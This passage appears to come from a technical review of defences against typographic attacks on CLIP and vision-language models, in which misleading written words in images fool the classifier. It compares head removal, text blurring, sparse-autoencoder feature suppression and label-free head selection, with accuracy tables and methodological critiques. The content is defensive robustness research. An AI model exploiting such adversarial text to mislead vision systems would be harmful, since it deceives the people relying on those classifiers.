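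The researchers then labelled each head in the late layers with sentences from a pool of 3,498. Their algorithm repeatedly picks the sentence whose text embedding explains the most remaining variation in the head's output. For one head in the second-to-last layer of ViT-L/14, the top five sentences were "A photo with the letter V" and the same sentence with F, D, T and X. Other heads seemed to specialise in colours, shapes or places, though many had no clear role.

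"Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition" tested head removal on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds that can mislead a classifier. In ViT-L/14, removing the heads that represent location raised accuracy for the worst-affected group from 47.7% to 72.9%, while removing the best of five random sets of ten heads raised it to 57.7%. In ViT-H/14, removing the location heads raised it only from 37.2% to 43.3%. The paper did not test whether removing the letter head stops typographic attacks.

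### How Dyslexify chooses heads

In 2025, Hufe and colleagues applied this idea to typographic attacks with a method called Dyslexify. It needs no training in the usual sense, only repeated tests of the model with different heads switched off.

The researchers first measured how much each attention head attends to writing. They drew text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs that contained little writing, so they knew which patches the text covered. For each photograph, they divided the class token's attention to the text patches by its attention to all patches, then added up the results for each head. A head that spread its attention evenly over 14 rows of patches would give about 14% of it to text that filled two rows. In ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, and all were in the second half of the network. Linear probes for the written word become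 accurate only after these layers.

The program then goes through the heads in order of their scores. It switches off each one together with those already chosen, and measures accuracy on ImageNet-100 with and without misleading text:

- If attacked accuracy doesn't improve, the program skips the head.
- If it improves and clean accuracy is still less than one percentage point below that of the original model, the program adds the head to the set.
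- If clean accuracy has fallen by a point or more, the program stops. It also stops after ten skipped heads in a row.

Switching off a head means setting what it adds to the class token to zero. The patches keep their own vectors, and the model's weights don't change.

The table gives the accuracy of five OpenCLIP models, in percent, before and after the removal. The reading test uses IIIT5K, the collection of cropped photographs of words, with a short list of possible answers for each image.

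| Model | Heads removed | Sticky-note photographs | ImageNet-100 with added text | ImageNet-100, clean (change) | Word reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 53.9 → 85.0 | 46.9 → 66.8 | +0.6 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 | 50.6 → 60.6 | 51.9 → 72.2 | −0.2 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 | 45.6 → 72.2 | 54.1 → 75.3 | −0.3 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 | 57.8 → 67.2 | 46.7 → 68.8 | −0.7 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
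| ViT-bigG | 26 | 48.3 → 68.3 | 61.9 → 78.6 | −0.3 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

Hufe and colleagues report that these sets make up 4.5% to 10.1% of each model's heads. Their totals assume 12 heads per layer in every model, but the larger models have 16. With the correct totals, the range is 3.4% to 7.6%.

The gains on ImageNet-100 with added text are similar across models, at 17 to 22 points, but on the sticky-note photographs they range from 9 to 31 points. Part of this spread is probably chance, because the photographs show only 20 objects. Some models may also process handwriting partly in other heads, which the program could miss because it chose heads using printed words on ImageNet-100.

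Dyslexify does well on photographs of food, where the 2022 projection did worst. It raised accuracy on Food101 images with misleading text by 20 to 29 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 1.2. The largest loss on clean images in any of the three ordinary test sets was 1.7 points, for ViT-L on aircraft. In a version of ViT-L adapted to diagnose skin lesions, misleading text reduced accuracy on a melanoma test from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing attention heads brought it back to 81.4%.

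Word-reading accuracy falls by 12 to 30 points on the short list. On a list of 1,000 words, the smallest loss is 8.6 points, in ViT-H. Hufe and colleagues conclude that the altered models are unsuitable for any task that benefits from reading. Even so, ViT-H keeps about four fifths of its reading accuracy on the short list while gaining over 20 points under attack. Written words evidently also reach the embedding through parts of the encoder other than the chosen heads.

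### Blurring the text first

A much simpler defence is to find the writing with text detection software and blur it before the image reaches CLIP. When Hufe and colleagues tried this on ImageNet-100 with added text, it beat Dyslexify in all five models, by 10.8 points in ViT-G and by 1.7 to 4.6 points in the others. Blurring changed clean accuracy by no more than 0.3 points, and adding Dyslexify on top brought no real benefit.

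The test favored the detector because the words were printed in three common typefaces. The researchers report no results for blurring handwritten words. Blurring also requires running a second model on every image, whereas Dyslexify adds no computation once the heads are chosen. But anyone who already runs text detection on their images has little reason to alter the encoder for classification alone.

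*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes a method that uses a text detector but hides the writing inside the encoder. Vision transformers tend to produce a few unusually large patch vectors, and a small set of neurons controls where they appear. The method uses those neurons to move the large vectors onto the patches that contain text. Masking the text in the image itself reduced the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's CLIP from 50.5% to 7.6%. Moving the large vectors worked about as well and involved about 0.02% of the neurons.

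### Suppressing sparse features

Switching off a head removes everything it contributes, including any information about objects. A sparse autoencoder allows finer control. It is a small network trained to rewrite a vector h as a sum of many possible features, of which only a few are active for any one image:

h = Σⱼ fⱼ(h) nⱼ + b + error

Here nⱼ is the fixed direction of feature j, fⱼ(h) is its strength in this image, and b is a constant. Joseph and colleagues, in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained such autoencoders on ViT-B/32, where each vector has 768 numbers and each autoencoder has 49,152 features.

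To find the features that respond to writing, the researchers compared ImageNet-100 images with copies that had a misleading word added. They selected every feature whose average strength was higher on the copies by more than a set threshold. To catch any the comparison had missed, they added features whose directions had a cosine above 0.2 with that of a feature already selected. This gave 495 features, about 1% of the total, which they set to zero in the last layer, just before the final matrix.

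Removing text features with the autoencoder resembles a projection, since both remove chosen directions near the output, but the autoencoder subtracts a direction only when its feature is active. Suppose the vector for an image of a dog with no writing has a component of 0.3 along a text direction because of the pattern of the dog's fur. A projection deletes that component, but the autoencoder leaves it unchanged if the text feature is inactive. This matters a lot with so many features, because a projection that removed 495 independent directions would leave only 273 of the 768 dimensions for every image.

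Accuracy rose from 54% to 79% on the sticky-note photographs, from 66% to 72% on RTA-100 and from 63% to 67% on the PAINT photographs. ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The learned prefix of Azuma and Matsui scored 83%, 73% and 66% on the first three sets. Because the prefix changes the text embeddings and the autoencoder changes the image embedding, Joseph and colleagues could combine them. The combination scored 88% on the sticky notes but hardly improved accuracy on the other two sets.

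### Sparse features for each head

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (November 2026), Liu and colleagues use sparse features to decide which heads to switch off. They train a separate set of features for every head in the last fifth of the layers, using ImageNet photographs without their labels. When they trained one set for all the heads in a layer, the features mixed the heads almost at random. The strongest head accounted for only 10% to 14% of a typical feature, compared with 6% to 8% by chance.

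They then give each head two scores. To compute the clarity score, they take the images that activate a feature most strongly and average the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings over all pairs. If the feature responds to mallards, the images all show similar birds and the score is high. If it responds to lettering, they may show a camera, a book cover and a street sign, and the score is low. A low average score across a head's features suggests that the head carries text.

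The text attribution score uses images with a strip of text along one edge. For each patch j, it estimates how much a feature would grow if the class token paid more attention to that patch:

attribution of patch j = aⱼ (gⱼ − b), with b = Σⱼ aⱼ gⱼ

where aⱼ is the attention to the patch and gⱼ is how well the patch's content matches the feature. Suppose that a text patch has a = 0.2 and g = 3, and two other patches each have a = 0.4 and g = 0.5. Then b is 1, the text patch gets 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and the others get −0.2 each. Negative values count as zero. The score is the average attribution of the text patches divided by the sum of that average and the average for the other patches, so here it is 1.

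The researchers select heads whose clarity score is at least one standard deviation below their layer's average. In each selected head, they make the class token attend only to itself, so it receives nothing from the patches through that head.

A gated version does this only when a head is unusually active. It measures the size φ of the head's contribution to the class token and switches the head off if

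(φ − μ) / σ > θ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of φ on ordinary images. The researchers call their scores label-free, and choosing heads by clarity does require no labels. But they chose the threshold θ by its accuracy on attacked images with known labels, and they also tuned the cut-off for the text attribution score on a small synthetic set.

The table gives average accuracy in percent over five OpenCLIP models, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. For the last column, an image-editing model added misleading words to ImageNet-100 photographs in seven styles, including neon signs, speech balloons and engraved plates.

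| Method | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Sticky notes | PAINT photographs | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Learned prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Clarity score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Text attribution score | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| Clarity score, gated | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |
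| Text attribution score, gated | 81.2 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 76.2 |

With the clarity score, accuracy on clean images fell by 1.0 points on average, but by 3.3 points in ViT-bigG/14, from 85.4% to 82.1%. Gating reduced that model's loss to 0.4 points, but lowered its accuracy on the sticky notes from 83.1% to 74.4%. Its accuracy on the edited images rose slightly.

The sticky-note column doesn't compare the methods on the same photographs. Liu and colleagues describe the set as having 171 images, but their percentages for their own methods and the undefended models fit 160 images, and those for the two rival defences fit 180. Their July 2026 paper scores undefended models on 180 images, and each model gets 19 or 20 more right than in November. The 20 extra photographs must therefore be very easy, perhaps one of each object without a misleading note. Leaving them out would lower the learned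 prefix's score to about 64% and Dyslexify's to about 59%, so the comparison understates the new method's advantage.

The clarity score ranks heads poorly when many images contain the same written word. When the researchers scored heads on images that each contained one of five words, the ranking's correlation with the heads' measured effects fell from 0.611 to 0.166 in ViT-B/16 and from 0.280 to zero in ViT-H/14. Images that share a written word lie close together in CLIP's embedding space, so lettering features looked like object features. Computing the cosines with DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions, solved the problem.

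### The July paper and its random directions

In July 2026, the same researchers published *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*. It uses the same text attribution score and five models, and largely the same test sets, but no trained features. Liu and colleagues instead draw random directions in each head's output, 16 times as many as the head has dimensions, and average the score over them. Scoring the heads takes 8 to 46 seconds per model on one graphics processor. The November paper doesn't cite the July one.

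The results are nearly the same. The July version averaged 71.7% on RTA-100 and 77.0% on the edited images, compared with 70.8% and 76.7% for the text attribution score in November. Its average on the sticky notes was 78.7%, but without the 20 easy photographs this would be about 76%, almost exactly the November result.

The trained features therefore add little to the text attribution score. In one of the November paper's checks, a ranking that used no trained features predicted the heads' effects better than the text attribution score did. The features are needed for the clarity score, which gave the best sticky-note result and can choose heads without any added text.

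### What happens with random heads

Switching off late heads could help simply because it weakens everything the late layers contribute, including text. To test this, Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of late heads for each model, all the same size as the set chosen by clarity score. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Chosen heads, edited images | Random heads, average | Random heads, best of 20 | Chosen heads, clean | Random heads, clean average |
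|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +18.6 | −5.1 | +11.8 | −0.4 | −11.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | +14.6 | −0.8 | +11.7 | −0.3 | −8.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | +23.3 | +7.9 | +16.5 | −0.5 | −4.3 |
| ViT-g/14 | +18.5 | +4.8 | +16.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | +12.8 | −3.7 | +12.6 | −3.3 | −8.9 |

Random heads helped on average in two of the five models, ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, so part of the gain there may not depend on finding the right heads. The chosen heads beat the best random set in every model, though by only 0.2 points in ViT-bigG/14. The difference between chosen and random heads is clearer in the clean scores, which random sets lowered by 4 to 12 points on average and by 62 points in the worst case.

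This test and the score for scrambled letters both suggest that the chosen heads carry text, most convincingly in ViT-H/14, but neither shows that they carry only text. An attacker might also find writing that reaches the embedding through heads with intermediate scores, which the method leaves unchanged.

### Why chat models need more than a clean class token

Many chat models that accept images don't use CLIP's class token. LLaVA, for example, passes the vectors of the individual patches to its language model. Dyslexify changes only what the heads add to the class token, so the patches that cover a sticky note still contain its lettering, and the language model can read it. Hufe and colleagues note this limitation and didn't test their method on chat models.

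Liu and colleagues adapted their method by setting the output of the chosen heads to zero for all patches. They tested it on RIO-Bench, which asks multiple-choice questions about objects in images with misleading text. The attacked images come in easy, medium and hard versions. On the easy ones, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 52.3% in Gemma-3 12B and from 74.1% to 75.8% in Qwen3-VL 8B, while InternVL3.5's accuracy hardly changed. Gemma-3 12B answers 94.6% of the questions correctly when the images contain no misleading text, so the method recovers only about a twentieth of the accuracy that the model loses to the attack.

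These small gains are understandable. In CLIP, information about the word has to move from the patches to the class token, and a few late heads carry much of it. In a chat model, the patches that show the word already contain this information, and the early layers have processed it before the chosen heads run.

For Gemma-3 12B, Liu and colleagues also tried one random set of heads. It scored about the same as the chosen heads on the easy images (51.8% compared with 51.7%) and the same on the medium ones (49.6%). The choice mattered only on the hard images, where the chosen heads scored 46.9% and the random ones 46.0%. The unmodified model scored 46.7% on those images. The researchers therefore do not claim that their selection beats random heads in chat models.

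### Comparison with a projection at the output

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have tested the 2022 projection and a head-removal method on the same model and images. Hufe and colleagues cite the projection but don't test it, and neither Joseph and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues include it in their results. The figures in the table therefore come from different models and tests.

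| | Output projection, visual | Dyslexify | Sparse features, last layer | Heads chosen by clarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Train one matrix on stored embeddings | 1 to 7 hours of testing heads | Train an autoencoder | Train features for every late head |
| Extra work per image | One small matrix multiplication | None | One pass through the autoencoder | None, or a simple check per head if gated |
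| Clean accuracy | −6 points on ImageNet, −12 on ten datasets | At most −0.7 on ImageNet-100, −1.7 on aircraft | −0.7 on ImageNet | −1.0 on ImageNet-100, −0.2 if gated |
| Word reading | Almost none by matching with text | 8 to 30 points lower | Not measured | Not measured |
| Undoing the removal | Keep the full embedding | Run the encoder again | Run the encoder again | Run the encoder again |

The difference in clean accuracy is the strongest argument for acting inside the encoder, but the tests aren't equally hard. ImageNet-100 has only 100 classes, so a small loss of detail causes fewer errors than it would among 1,000. The food results are more informative because both methods were tested on the same 101 dishes. The projection lowered accuracy on clean photographs by 29 points, while Dyslexify lowered it by at most 1.2. The models differ, but probably not enough to explain such a large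 gap.

The learned prefix allows an indirect comparison between head removal and the projection, since several teams tested it. In Azuma and Matsui's retest, the projection and the prefix had nearly equal average accuracy on real attacks, but the projection lost far more accuracy on clean images. On ViT-L, the prefix reached 82.8% on the sticky notes, compared with 60.6% for Dyslexify, while Dyslexify was ahead by 8.8 points on RTA-100. These results suggest that head removal's main advantage over the projection is that it does less damage to ordinary images, and that its advantage under attack depends on the model and the test.

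The reading scores are even harder to compare. On IIIT5K with 1,000 possible words, full CLIP scored 69.43% in the 2022 study, but an unmodified ViT-L scored about 36% in the test by Hufe and colleagues. The two teams must have run the test differently, so the scores are useful mainly for measuring changes within each study.

The projection is easier to reverse than head removal, because a search engine that stores full embeddings can choose a projection matrix for each query. After head removal, the stored embedding lacks the text information, and the search engine has to process the image again to recover it.

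The decomposition by Gandelsman and colleagues suggests a way around this. A program could store the summed contribution of the text heads as a second vector, then subtract it from the full embedding whenever the text is unwanted. This would leave in the heads' effect on later layers, so it would remove somewhat less than switching them off. The second vector might also be useful for finding images by the words written in them. Gandelsman and colleagues used the output of single heads to find images with similar colors or the same number of objects, but nobody seems to have measured how well the text heads alone can identify a word.

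Researchers could easily compare the two methods directly on OpenAI's ViT-B/32, for which the 2022 matrices are available. They could choose heads for that model in about an hour, then run both methods on the sticky notes, RTA-100, the ten ordinary datasets and IIIT5K, with blurring and random heads as baselines. They could also train a new projection on the embeddings that remain after head removal, to see how much more text it can remove.
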